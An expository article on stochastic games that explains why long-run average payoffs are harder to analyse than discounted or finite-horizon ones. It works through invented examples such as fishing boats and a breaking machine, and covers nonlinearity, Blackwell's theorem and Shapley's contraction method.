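# Why long-run average payoffs in stochastic games are harder to analyse than discounted or finite-horizon payoffs

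## Stochastic games and four ways to total their payoffs

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly while their surroundings change in response. At each stage, the game is in some state and the players choose actions at the same time. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually call it a Markov game.

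A stochastic game produces a stream of payoffs, and to compare strategies one has to reduce that stream to a single number. One can add the payoffs up to a deadline, add them up to a random stopping time, add them with less weight on later payoffs, or take the average per stage over infinite time. The average has been the hardest of these to analyse. In *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs*, Zhang and Mu (2024) write that games with average payoffs have received little attention, particularly from designers of learning algorithms, because the mathematics is difficult. Part of that difficulty is common to all stochastic games, however one totals the payoffs, and has to be separated from the part that is specific to averaging.

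### States, actions and transitions

Formally, a finite stochastic game consists of:

- a finite set N of players and a finite set S of states;
- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions;
- for each player i, a payoff function rᵢ(s, a), where s is the current state and a is the action profile, a list of one action per player;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′.

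A stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, in which the same players play the same one-shot game over and over. In the traditional version of the model, which Sorin sets out in *Classification and Basic Tools*, all players see the current state before they act and everyone's actions afterwards. In Zhang and Mu's model, players see the states but only their own actions and payoffs.

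Most of what follows uses a small invented example. Two boats fish the same water, and the stock of fish is either full or poor. With a full stock, a boat earns 3 by fishing lightly and 4 by fishing hard. With a poor stock, it earns 0 by fishing lightly and 1 by fishing hard. Whatever the current stock, the probability that it is full at the next stage is 0.9 if both boats fish lightly, 0.5 if exactly one fishes hard, and 0.1 if both do.

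Suppose the stock starts full, boat A fishes hard and boat B fishes lightly. A earns 4 and B earns 3. The next stock is equally likely to be full or poor. Suppose it is poor. Both boats see this, fish lightly and earn 0 each. The third stage will then start with a full stock with probability 0.9.

Fishing hard brought A one extra unit at the first stage but cut the chance of a full stock at the second stage from 0.9 to 0.5. A full stock is worth 3 more to a boat than a poor one, however the boat fishes, so A's expected loss at the second stage was 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Whether A gained overall depends on how much the second stage counts. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, call this trade-off between present payoffs and future states a defining feature of stochastic games and point out that it takes a different form under each way of totalling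 payoffs.

### Strategies and the long run of states

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action probabilities in every possible situation. Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes strategies by how much of the past they use. A history-dependent strategy may use everything the player has observed, such as "fish lightly until the other boat fishes hard, then always fish hard". A Markov strategy may use only the current state and the stage number, such as "fish lightly up to stage 49 and hard from stage 50". A stationary strategy may use only the current state, such as "fish lightly when the stock is full and hard when it is poor".

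These classes differ greatly in size. A stationary strategy for one boat is two numbers, the probabilities of fishing hard with a full stock and with a poor one. A history-dependent strategy needs a probability for every possible history. Even with the first state known, there are 8¹⁰ histories at stage 11, more than a billion. This is one reason Zhang and Mu, like most people who work on learning, consider only stationary strategies.

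Stationary strategies are also convenient because, when all players use them, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Suppose both boats fish lightly when the stock is full and hard when it is poor. The stock is then full at the next stage with probability 0.9 if it is full now, and with probability 0.1 if it is poor now. If the stock is full now with probability p, it is full at the next stage with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which equals p only when p = 1/2. The probabilities (1/2, 1/2) are therefore unchanged by one more step, and they are called the stationary distribution of the chain. Over a long time the stock is full at half the stages, so each boat averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If both boats always fish lightly, the stock is full at nine stages in ten and each boat averages 2.7.

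When a chain has only one stationary distribution, the long-run average payoff is the average of the expected payoffs in each state, weighted by the stationary probability of that state. But a chain can have several stationary distributions. In a game with two absorbing states, which play never leaves once it enters them, each absorbing state has its own stationary distribution, so the long-run average depends on where play ends up. Zhang and Mu exclude such games by assuming that every profile of stationary strategies produces an ergodic chain, whose state probabilities converge to the same distribution from any starting state.

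The definition of a solution depends on whether the players' interests are directly opposed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With average payoffs, "always fish lightly" is an equilibrium for the two boats. A boat that switched to always fishing hard would find the stock full only half the time and earn ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 instead of 2.7, and no other deviation earns more than 2.7.

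In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Thuijsman and Vrieze, in *Total Reward Stochastic Games and Sensitive Average Reward Strategies*, compare the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee against every opposing strategy with the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. If the two payoffs are equal, that number is the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees the value to within ε is ε-optimal. The ε is needed with average payoffs because in some zero-sum games a player can guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to the value but not the value itself.

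### The four payoff models

Write r₁, r₂, r₃, … for one player's stage payoffs and E for the expectation over the random transitions and the players' own randomising. Zhang and Mu, citing Solan and Vieille, name four classic models:

- Total payoff to a deadline: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], where n is a fixed last stage.
- Total payoff to a random stop: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ], where the last stage k is random.
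- Discounted payoff: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.
- Average payoff: E[lim (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n], with the limit taken as n grows without bound.

Game theorists often divide the deadline total by n and multiply the discounted total by the discount rate λ = 1 − γ. A constant payoff of 1 is then worth 1 under both, which makes them easy to compare with the average. For a fixed n or γ, the rescaling does not change which strategies are best.

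The choice of model affects how the boats should fish. With a deadline, hard fishing at the last stage causes no later loss, so both boats fish hard there. At every earlier stage, the expected loss of 1.2 outweighs the gain of 1, so they fish lightly. This strategy is Markov but not stationary, which supports Farina's remark that stationary strategies are typically not optimal when there is a deadline. With discounting, the expected loss shrinks to 1.2γ. Against a partner who always fishes lightly, light fishing is best if γ is above 5/6 and hard fishing is best if γ is below it. With average payoffs, there is no last stage or discount, and always fishing lightly is a best reply.

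Random stopping is the oldest of the four. Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, recall that Shapley introduced stochastic games with the condition that play ends with probability 1, and they study games without it. Shapley required a positive chance of stopping after every stage, whatever the state and the actions. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if this chance is never below s and no stage payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s, which is finite even though play has no fixed end.

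The same geometric series connects stopping with discounting. Suppose that after each stage play stops with the constant probability 1 − γ, independently of everything else. Stage 1 takes place for certain, stage 2 with probability γ, stage 3 with probability γ², and stage t with probability γᵗ⁻¹. A payoff counts only if its stage takes place, so the expected total is

E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …,

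which is the discounted payoff with discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, play lasts 100 stages on average. The equality holds for expectations only. If every stage pays 1, the discounted total is exactly 100, while the total to the random stop may be 3 or 400. It also needs the stopping probability to be constant. Where the chance of stopping varies with the state or the actions, as Shapley allowed, no single γ does the job.

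Because of this overlap many authors do not count random stopping separately. Hansen and colleagues list three models: discounted, finite-horizon and long-run average.

### One stream under each model

We can compare a player who receives 0 for 100 stages and 1 at every later stage with one who receives 1 at every stage from the start.

| Payoff model | 0 for 100 stages, then 1 for ever | 1 from the start |
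|---|---|---|
| Deadline at stage 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Deadline at stage 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.9, or stopping with probability 0.1 | 0.0003 | 10 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.99, or stopping with probability 0.01 | 36.6 | 100 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.999, or stopping with probability 0.001 | 904.8 | 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The discounted entries come from the formula γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). If play continues after each stage with probability γ, then γ¹⁰⁰ is the probability that it continues past the first 100 stages, and 1/(1 − γ) is the expected number of further stages if it does.

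The two streams have the same long-run average. After n stages the mean payoff of the delayed stream is (n − 100)/n, which tends to 1. It would still tend to 1 if the delay lasted a million stages, or if the payoff in each stage of the delay were −1000. If two streams differ only in their first m stages, and all their payoffs are at most M in absolute value, their means after n stages differ by at most 2Mm/n. This difference goes to zero as n grows, so changing a finite number of stages doesn't affect the long-run average.

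A discount factor γ close to 1 reproduces this only partly. If the delayed stream opens with 100 zeros, γ must be at least about 0.993 for it to be worth half as much as the constant stream. With 1,000 zeros, γ must be at least about 0.9993. For any fixed γ, a long enough run of zeros brings the delayed stream's discounted value arbitrarily close to 0, while its average stays at 1.

The long-run average does not depend on payoffs in the opening stages, which suits some applications. Zhang and Mu argue that the average may be the more realistic model when players act at high frequency within a short time, since they then have little reason to value one stage above the next. But the average can also hide differences that matter to a player. In an example from Thuijsman and Vrieze, player 1 receives either 1 or −1 once, depending on the starting state, and 0 ever after. The average is 0 from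 both starting states, although player 1 prefers the one that gives 1.

They separate such cases with a further criterion, the total reward, which is the long-run average of the running totals. The stream 2, −2, 2, −2, … has running totals 2, 0, 2, 0, …, so its total reward is 1, which is what the player holds on average. The criterion refines the average only where the average value is 0, because elsewhere the running totals go to plus or minus infinity.

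### When the average does not exist

A finite-horizon total always exists, and a discounted total exists whenever the stage payoffs are bounded, but the long-run average may not exist even then. Suppose a player receives 0 at stage 1, 1 at stages 2 to 10, 0 at stages 11 to 100, 1 at stages 101 to 1,000, and so on, with each block ending at ten times the stage number where the previous one ended. The mean payoff is 0.9 after 10 stages, 0.09 after 100, 0.909 after 1,000 and 0.0909 after 10,000. Each new block is nine times as long as all the earlier stages combined, so the mean keeps moving between values near 1/11 and values near 10/11 and never converges.

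Even a single player in a single state, with one action that pays 0 and another that pays 1, can produce the stream by choosing actions by stage number, which a Markov strategy allows. Stationary strategies cannot cause this problem in a finite game, because the time averages of a finite Markov chain's transition probabilities always converge, a classical result that Neyman states in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. Each profile of stationary strategies therefore has a well-defined average payoff from each starting state, so Zhang and Mu can use an ordinary limit in their definition. A definition that allows all strategies must also specify how to evaluate payoffs when the limit does not exist.

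The usual remedy is to take the lower or upper limit of the mean payoff, which is the smallest or largest number that the mean keeps coming arbitrarily close to. In the example, these limits are 1/11 and 10/11. Both exist for every bounded stream of payoffs. Thuijsman and Vrieze use the lower limit, which they describe as player 1's worst-case viewpoint.

We must still choose whether to take the expectation or the limit first. Neyman shows with a one-player example that the order matters. The player has an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0, and a fair coin toss early in play decides between two schedules. Each schedule alternates between blocks of 1 and blocks of 0 whose end points grow like factorials, and one schedule pays 1 exactly where the other pays 0. Before the toss, the expected payoff at every later stage is 1/2, so the expected means converge to 1/2. On either schedule,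 however, the blocks grow so fast that the mean actually received keeps returning to values near 0. The lower limit of the expected means is therefore 1/2, while the expectation of the lower limit is 0. Thuijsman and Vrieze define the average payoff as the lower limit of the expected means. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, use the expectation of the lower limit, which is never larger and so gives a stronger guarantee.

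Hansen and colleagues use the term "undiscounted approach" for choosing one of these limits as the payoff of infinite play and then looking for strategies that do well by it. They contrast it with the uniform approach, which assigns no payoff to infinite play. In the uniform approach, the players know the game will be long but not how long, and each wants one strategy that does well in every sufficiently long finite game and for every sufficiently small discount rate. In Sorin's definition, player 1 can guarantee an amount v if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy and a number N such that the strategy gives player 1 an expected average payoff of at least v − ε per stage in every game of N or more stages, against every opposing strategy. If player 2 can hold player 1 to the same v in the same sense, v is the uniform value.

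N must not depend on the opponent's strategy. In the stream with 100 zeros, the mean payoff is within ε of 1 in every game of at least 100/ε stages. If the opponent can extend the opening run of zeros to any finite length, the long-run average against each particular strategy is still 1, but no single N works against all of them, because the opponent can always choose an opening longer than N. A guarantee about the lower limit allows this, but a uniform guarantee does not. Mertens and Neyman proved that in finite zero-sum games a single ε-optimal strategy can provide both guarantees.

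For the uniform value, a player must also fix a strategy before knowing the length of the game, whereas the limit of the values of n-stage games as n grows allows a new strategy for each n. Sorin notes that if the uniform value exists, the values of the n-stage games converge to it, and so do the values of the discounted games as λ shrinks to 0. But convergence of those values alone does not guarantee a single strategy that works for every large n.

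## A two-state machine: how transitions make payoffs nonlinear

A stochastic game with one state is a matrix game that the players repeat. In a matrix game, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own strategy, and much of learning theory depends on this linearity. Zhang and Mu point out that stochastic games lose it under all four ways of totalling payoffs, because the players' strategies influence the transition probabilities. Two states are enough to show how this happens and what the average payoff adds to it.

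### Linear payoffs in a single state

In a matrix game, each player chooses one action and a table gives the payoff for every combination. Suppose player 1 receives 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, and player 2 chooses heads with probability 0.7. Player 1 then expects 0.7 from heads and 0.3 from tails. If player 1 chooses heads with probability p, the expected payoff is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is linear in p. The payoff is 0.38 at p = 0.2 and 0.54 at p = 0.6. At the midpoint, p = 0.4, it is 0.46, halfway between the two.

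The same holds for any number of actions. If player 1 plays action a with probability x(a), and u(a) is the expected payoff of a against the opponent's strategy, then player 1's expected payoff is the sum of x(a)u(a) over all actions. Since u(a) does not depend on x, averaging two strategies averages their payoffs. This remains true when the game is repeated, as long as the players use stationary strategies and any chance of stopping is constant. Every stage then has the same expected payoff, and each of the four models at most multiplies it by a constant.

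### A machine that breaks

Suppose a machine is either good or broken. A good machine gives its owner a payoff of 1 per stage and breaks before the next stage with probability b. A broken machine gives 0. At each stage when the machine is broken, the owner either repairs it, so that it is good at the next stage, or waits. A stationary strategy for the owner is a single number x, the probability of repairing. Repairs are free, so x = 1 is best, but the example is meant to show how the payoff varies with x.

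Let g be the long-run fraction of stages at which the machine is good. Breakdowns occur at a fraction gb of all stages and repairs at a fraction (1 − g)x. These two fractions must be equal in the long run, since the machine cannot break twice without a repair in between. Solving gb = (1 − g)x gives g = x/(x + b). The payoff is 1 at a good stage and 0 at a broken one, so the average payoff is also x/(x + b).

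When b = 0.1, an owner who never repairs averages 0, and one who always repairs averages 1/1.1 = 0.909. An owner who repairs with probability 0.5 averages 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, whereas a linear payoff would give the midpoint, 0.455. A good spell lasts 10 stages on average, and a broken spell lasts 1 stage if x = 1 and 2 stages if x = 0.5, so halving the repair probability lengthens the average cycle only from 11 stages to 12. Lowering x from 0.5 to 0 reduces the average payoff from 0.833 to 0, because the machine then stays broken forever after its first breakdown.

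The owner can also get 0.455 by tossing a fair coin once, before play starts, and then either always repairing or never repairing. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities of such a lottery over complete strategies. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, recalls Kuhn's theorem, by which a player can reproduce any lottery of this kind by randomising separately at each stage. But the equivalent strategy generally needs memory. Here the owner would repair with probability 1/2 at the first broken stage and repeat that choice at every later one, whereas under a stationary strategy the owner tosses a new coin at every broken stage. Working with lotteries keeps payoffs linear, but the number of strategies to weigh grows very quickly with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ stationary strategies without randomising, about 10³⁰.

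Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, derives a formula for mixing actions in one state when play can get from every state to every other. Suppose two strategies differ only in that state, visit it at fractions f₁ and f₂ of all stages, and average V₁ and V₂. A player who follows the first strategy with probability q at each visit, and otherwise the second, averages

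V = [qV₁/f₁ + (1 − q)V₂/f₂] / [q/f₁ + (1 − q)/f₂].

Each strategy's weight is proportional to 1/f, the mean number of stages from one visit to the next. With b = 0.1, the machine returns to the broken state every 11 stages on average if x = 1 and every 3 stages if x = 0.2. These strategies average 0.909 and 0.667. Their midpoint, x = 0.6, gives them weights 11/14 and 3/14 and so averages 0.857, whereas equal weights would give 0.788. Because V is a weighted average of V₁ and V₂, mixing in one state can never lower the average payoff below both.

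### Two good strategies with a bad midpoint

When two strategies differ in two states, their midpoint can have a lower average payoff than either. Suppose there are two states, left and right. In each state, the player can stay for a payoff of 1 or move to the other state for a payoff of 0. One strategy is to stay on the left and move from the right. It gets 0 at most once and 1 at every other stage, so its long-run average is 1 from either starting state. The opposite strategy, to stay on the right and move from the left, also averages 1. Averaging the two strategies state by state gives a strategy that stays with probability 1/2 in both states. Its expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage, so its long-run average is also 1/2.

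The payoff dips between these two strategies. If the player stays with probability 1 − t on the left and t on the right, the average payoff is 1 − 2t(1 − t), which is 1 at t = 0 and t = 1 but 0.5 at t = 1/2. The stay-or-move payoff is therefore not concave in the pair of probabilities, because a concave function's value at the midpoint of two points is at least the mean of its values at those points. The machine's payoff is also nonlinear, but it is concave in x.

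The valley also appears with finite-horizon and discounted payoffs. If play starts on the left and lasts n stages, the first strategy earns an average of 1 per stage, the second earns (n − 1)/n, and the midpoint earns 1/2. The mean of the first two is 1 − 1/(2n), which is above 1/2 whenever n is at least 2. With discounting, if we multiply totals by 1 − γ, the strategies earn 1, γ and 1/2 respectively, and the mean of the first two, (1 + γ)/2, is above 1/2 for every positive γ.

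Ortner's counterexample is a close variant of this game in which the action that pays 0 leads to each state with probability 1/2. Two strategies can then each average 1, while a strategy that combines the wrong action from each averages 0. Ortner proves that if play can get from every state to every other under every stationary strategy, any combination or mixture of optimal strategies is also optimal.

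But this assumption does not make the payoff concave. Suppose that a choice to stay or move fails with probability 0.01, putting the player in the unintended state, while the payoff still depends on the choice. The player can now get from either state to the other under every strategy. The two one-sided strategies average 0.99 each, and their midpoint still averages 0.5. Always choosing to stay averages 1, so the one-sided strategies are no longer optimal and Ortner's theorem does not apply to them.

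### Why arguments from matrix games fail

Two well-known learning methods for matrix games depend on linearity. In fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best reply to it. No-regret learning uses a player's regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opposing actions, and drives the average regret per stage to zero. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, recall that if all players of a matrix game use no-regret learning, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over action profiles from which no player gains by committing in advance to one action.

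Both methods evaluate actions that the player did not take, which is easy in a matrix game. An alternative action at stage 50 would have earned its table entry against the opponent's action at that stage, whatever happened in the first 49 stages. Playing the same action at all T stages would therefore have earned T times its payoff against the opponent's average play, so the player only needs to know how often the opponent chose each action.

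Suppose the machine has a saboteur, whose loss equals the owner's gain and who breaks the machine with probability b at each stage when it is good. The saboteur uses b = 0.1 for a million stages and b = 0.9 for the next million, while the owner repairs with probability x = 0.5 throughout. The owner averages about 0.833 in the first half and 0.357 in the second, or 0.595 overall. Because good stages are more common in the first half, the owner sees sabotage at 34% of all good stages, less than the 50% average of the two sabotage probabilities. If the saboteur had used b = 0.34 throughout, the owner would also have averaged 0.595.

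The record is a poor guide to how other strategies would have performed, though. Always repairing would average 1/1.34 = 0.746 against a constant b = 0.34, but it would have averaged 0.718 against the saboteur's actual play. It would have raised the fraction of good stages only from 0.833 to 0.909 in the first half, but from 0.357 to 0.526 in the second, when sabotage was frequent, so the owner would have seen sabotage at 39% of good stages instead of 34%. The recorded frequencies depend on the owner's own strategy, so they cannot serve as a fixed description of the opponent.

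Yorulmaz and colleagues call this "a central obstruction" to carrying the no-regret argument over from matrix games. Changing strategy changes the distribution of future states, which also depends on how the opponents change their play over time. They study discounted games, so the obstruction is not specific to average payoffs. They still construct an algorithm that lets players who observe only their own feedback reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Under an assumption from complexity theory, they also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve comparable accuracy in that setting.

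### A jump that only the average has

So far the machine's average payoff has been a smooth function of x. If b = 0, the machine never breaks again after its first repair, and its average payoff when it starts broken is discontinuous at x = 0. For any positive x, the owner eventually repairs the machine with probability 1, and the payoff is 1 at every stage from then on, so the average is 1. If x = 0, the machine stays broken and the average is 0.

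The discounted payoff has no such jump. Let W be the discounted payoff from a broken machine, multiplied by 1 − γ. The first stage pays 0. After it, the machine is good for ever with probability x, and otherwise the owner is back in the same position. Hence W = γ[x + (1 − x)W], which gives

W = γx / (1 − γ(1 − x)).

This is continuous in x for every γ below 1. Its slope at x = 0 is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and 999 for γ = 0.999.

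The machine is still broken at stage t with probability (1 − x)ᵗ⁻¹. With a deadline at stage n, the mean payoff per stage is therefore 1 minus the average of 1, (1 − x), (1 − x)², …, (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. This is a polynomial in x, so it is also continuous, and its slope at x = 0 is (n − 1)/2.

| Payoff per stage | x = 0 | x = 0.001 | x = 0.01 | x = 0.1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stages | 0 | 0.048 | 0.366 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
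| 1,000 stages | 0 | 0.368 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.497 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.999 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As n grows or γ approaches 1, the entries in each column approach the average, but more slowly for smaller x. The discounted payoff equals 1/2 at x = (1 − γ)/γ, and that point moves towards 0 as γ approaches 1, so no single γ brings the discounted payoff close to the average for all x.

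Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that a small change of strategy can alter the average payoff drastically, which makes it harder to improve a strategy by small steps. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, show that with one player and finitely many states and actions, the average is continuous wherever the strategy gives every action a positive probability. It can therefore jump only where some action has probability zero, as at x = 0.

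In the repair example the jump doesn't hurt the owner, since any positive x gives the full payoff, but in other cases it can. Suppose the machine starts good, cannot be repaired, and breaks if the owner runs it carelessly. An owner who is never careless averages 1, while one who is careless with the same positive probability at every stage averages 0, even if that probability is one in a million. A learner that tries every action with at least some fixed probability would never come near the optimum here. Lee and Ryu's algorithm keeps every probability above a small floor, so they prove that it comes close to the best payoff among strategies that use every action, which may be less than the best payoff overall.

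These jumps arise because changing a probability between zero and a positive value can open or close an exit from a set of states. If b is positive, the machine's average is continuous at x = 0, but its slope there is 1/b, which is large when b is small. Assumptions that force the states to mix under every strategy, such as Zhang and Mu's, rule out the jumps but not the valley in the stay-or-move game.

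### One player still has an optimal stationary strategy

With a single player and finitely many states and actions, the payoff has a well-behaved optimum even though it is nonlinear, not concave and sometimes discontinuous. David Blackwell proved the central result in *Discrete dynamic programming* (1962). In the abstract, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, Blackwell describes the undiscounted problem as "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one and approaches it as a limiting case.

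Blackwell's theorem is that some stationary strategy without randomising is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Renault gives a short proof:

1. For each γ, a single player has an optimal stationary strategy that does not randomise. There are only finitely many such strategies.
2. The discounted payoffs of any one of them, from the various starting states, solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients are linear in γ. Each payoff is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
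3. The difference between two such payoffs is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ.
4. Beyond the last of these values, the ranking of the strategies never changes again, so a strategy that is optimal there remains optimal for every larger γ.

Suppose b = 0, the machine starts broken and a repair costs 9. Never repairing earns 0. Repairing at once earns −9 at the first stage and 1 at every later stage, so its discounted payoff, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 10γ − 9. The two payoffs are equal only at γ = 0.9. Repairing is best for every γ above 0.9 and also for the long-run average, which it raises from 0 to 1.

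Blackwell's strategy is optimal for the average in general, not just in this example. As γ approaches 1, the rescaled discounted payoff of a stationary strategy approaches its average payoff. For any other strategy, even one that depends on history, the lower limit of the mean payoffs is at most the lower limit of the rescaled discounted payoffs. No strategy beats Blackwell's for γ close to 1, so none can have a higher average. The jump doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't need continuity in the action probabilities because it compares a finite list of strategies, and such a list always has a best member.

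With a finite horizon, there may be no single strategy that is optimal in every sufficiently long game. In Renault's one-player example, this is because the player should change course three or four stages before the end.

Later work has made the average-payoff optimum easier to compute. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that when the discount factor γ is above some threshold, every strategy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also optimal for the average problem. When the payoffs and transition probabilities are rational numbers, they derive an explicit upper bound on this threshold from the minimum distance between the roots of a polynomial. Solving one discounted problem with γ at or above that bound therefore solves the average problem, without any assumption about which states can be reached from which others.

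They also note that linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, can find a strategy that is optimal for the average. A change of variables makes this possible even though the payoff is nonlinear. For the machine with free repairs, let g be the fraction of stages at which the machine is good, u the fraction at which the owner repairs, and w the fraction at which the owner waits. The task is to maximise g subject to g + u + w = 1 and bg = u, with no fraction negative. With b = 0.1, the solution is w = 0, u = 1/11 and g = 10/11. The repair probability is then x = u/(u + w) = 1. This division is nonlinear, but it is done only after the linear program has been solved. Problems in which the average depends on the starting state need more variables, but the program remains linear.

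Adding an opponent removes both simplifications. If a saboteur chooses b, the constraint bg = u contains a product of two unknowns, one for each player. The finite list is no longer enough, because a player may now have to randomise, and the best probabilities may keep changing as γ approaches its limit. In a two-player game called the Big Match, one player therefore has no stationary strategy that comes close to guaranteeing the value.

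## Discounted and finite games: what a contraction and a last stage provide

In 1953 Shapley reduced an endless zero-sum game to a set of matrix games, one for each state. The reduction works because a discount factor shrinks any error about the distant future. If the game has a known last stage, the players can use a similar reduction and work backwards from there. The average payoff satisfies a corresponding equation, but that equation is harder to solve without a discount factor or a last stage.

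### Replacing the future by a number

Suppose the players have a guess v(s′) of what the rest of the game is worth to player 1 from each possible next state s′. In the current state s, they then face an ordinary matrix game. Its entry for actions a and b is the current payoff plus the discounted expectation of the guess. Write val[…] for the value of the matrix game with the entries in brackets. Solving one matrix game in each state turns the old guesses into new ones:

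(Tv)(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The map T is the Shapley operator. Shapley's method is to start from any guesses and apply T again and again.

Raghavan works through a small example with γ = 0.5 in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. While the game is open, each player chooses A or B. Player 1 receives 3 from player 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and in either case the game stays open. If their choices differ, the game closes permanently and player 1 receives 0 at that stage and every later one.

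The closed state is worth 0. If the open state is worth v, the players face a matrix game with payoff 3 + v/2 if both choose A, 1 + v/2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A game with positive entries a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value ab/(a + b), which player 1 secures by choosing A with probability b/(a + b). Starting from v = 0 and repeatedly replacing v with the value of the matrix game gives 0.75, 0.977, 1.043 and 1.063, and the sequence tends to (2√13 − 4)/3, about 1.070. Player 1's optimal strategy is to choose A with probability 0.303 whenever the game is open.

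The value is irrational although all the data are rational, so no algorithm can compute it exactly with finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, points out that the same difficulty arises with average payoffs.

### Why each round shrinks the error

The proof that Shapley's method converges has three steps:

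1. If every entry of a matrix game changes by at most d, its value changes by at most d. Player 1's old optimal strategy still guarantees the old value minus d, and player 2's still holds player 1 to the old value plus d.
2. Suppose two sets of guesses, v and w, differ by at most d in every state. Their expectations over the next state also differ by at most d, whatever the actions. After multiplication by γ, the entries of the two matrix games differ by at most γd.
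3. By step 1, Tv and Tw therefore differ by at most γd in every state.

A map T is a contraction if it shrinks all distances by a fixed factor γ < 1. It cannot have two fixed points, because the distance d > 0 between them would have to satisfy d ≤ γd. Applying T repeatedly converges from any starting guess, since each change is at most γ times as large as the one before. The limit V is the only solution of V = TV.

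An initial error of 1 shrinks to at most γᵏ after k rounds. It falls to 0.001 within 66 rounds if γ = 0.9, within 688 if γ = 0.99 and within 6,905 if γ = 0.999. This bound is roughly 6.9/(1 − γ) rounds, so the guarantee weakens as the players become more patient. Convergence can be faster than this bound. In Raghavan's game, each round eventually multiplies the error by about 0.29 instead of 0.5, because under optimal play the game stays open with probability only 0.58 and the value of the closed state is already exact.

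It remains to show that V is the value of the infinite game. Let player 1 always play an optimal strategy of the current state's matrix game, computed with V as the guess. Then at every stage t, whatever has happened before and whatever player 2 does, the expectation of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) is at least V(sₜ). Multiply this inequality by γᵗ⁻¹ and add up the first n stages. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

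E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ] ≥ V(s₁) − γⁿE[V(sₙ₊₁)].

The last term goes to zero as n grows. Player 1 can therefore guarantee V(s₁) with a stationary strategy, even against an opponent who uses the whole history. The same argument for player 2 shows that V(s₁) is the value.

The guarantee also holds approximately when a player makes small mistakes at each stage. Sorin shows in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that if a player's strategy in each matrix game is optimal to within ε, the resulting stationary strategy is optimal to within ε/(1 − γ).

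### Working backwards from a deadline

Let Vₙ(s) be the value of the total payoff when n stages remain and the state is s. With no stages left, V₀ = 0. With one stage left, the players face the matrix game of current payoffs. With n stages left, they know what the remaining n − 1 are worth from each state, so

Vₙ(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₙ₋₁(s′)].

This procedure is backward induction. It uses Shapley's operator with γ = 1, but it does not need a contraction to shrink an initial error, because it starts from a known value and stops after n rounds.

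In Raghavan's game without discounting, the open state is worth 0.75 with one stage left, 1.193 with two and 1.440 with three. Player 1 should choose A with probability 0.25 with one stage left, 0.318 with two and 0.343 with three. The probability changes because keeping the game open is worth more when more stages remain. The matrix game at each stage depends only on the current state and the number of stages left, so the players have optimal Markov strategies and gain nothing from remembering earlier play.

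### General payoffs: existence without convergence

The contraction proof also depends on the game being zero-sum. Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. In Sorin's version of the proof, one takes a profile of stationary strategies and computes the discounted payoffs it gives from each state. As in Shapley's method, these payoffs represent future play in a one-stage game at each state, and each player picks best replies to the profile in these games. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile consists of best replies to itself, and this profile is an equilibrium. The theorem does not show how to find it, and finding it can be computationally hard.

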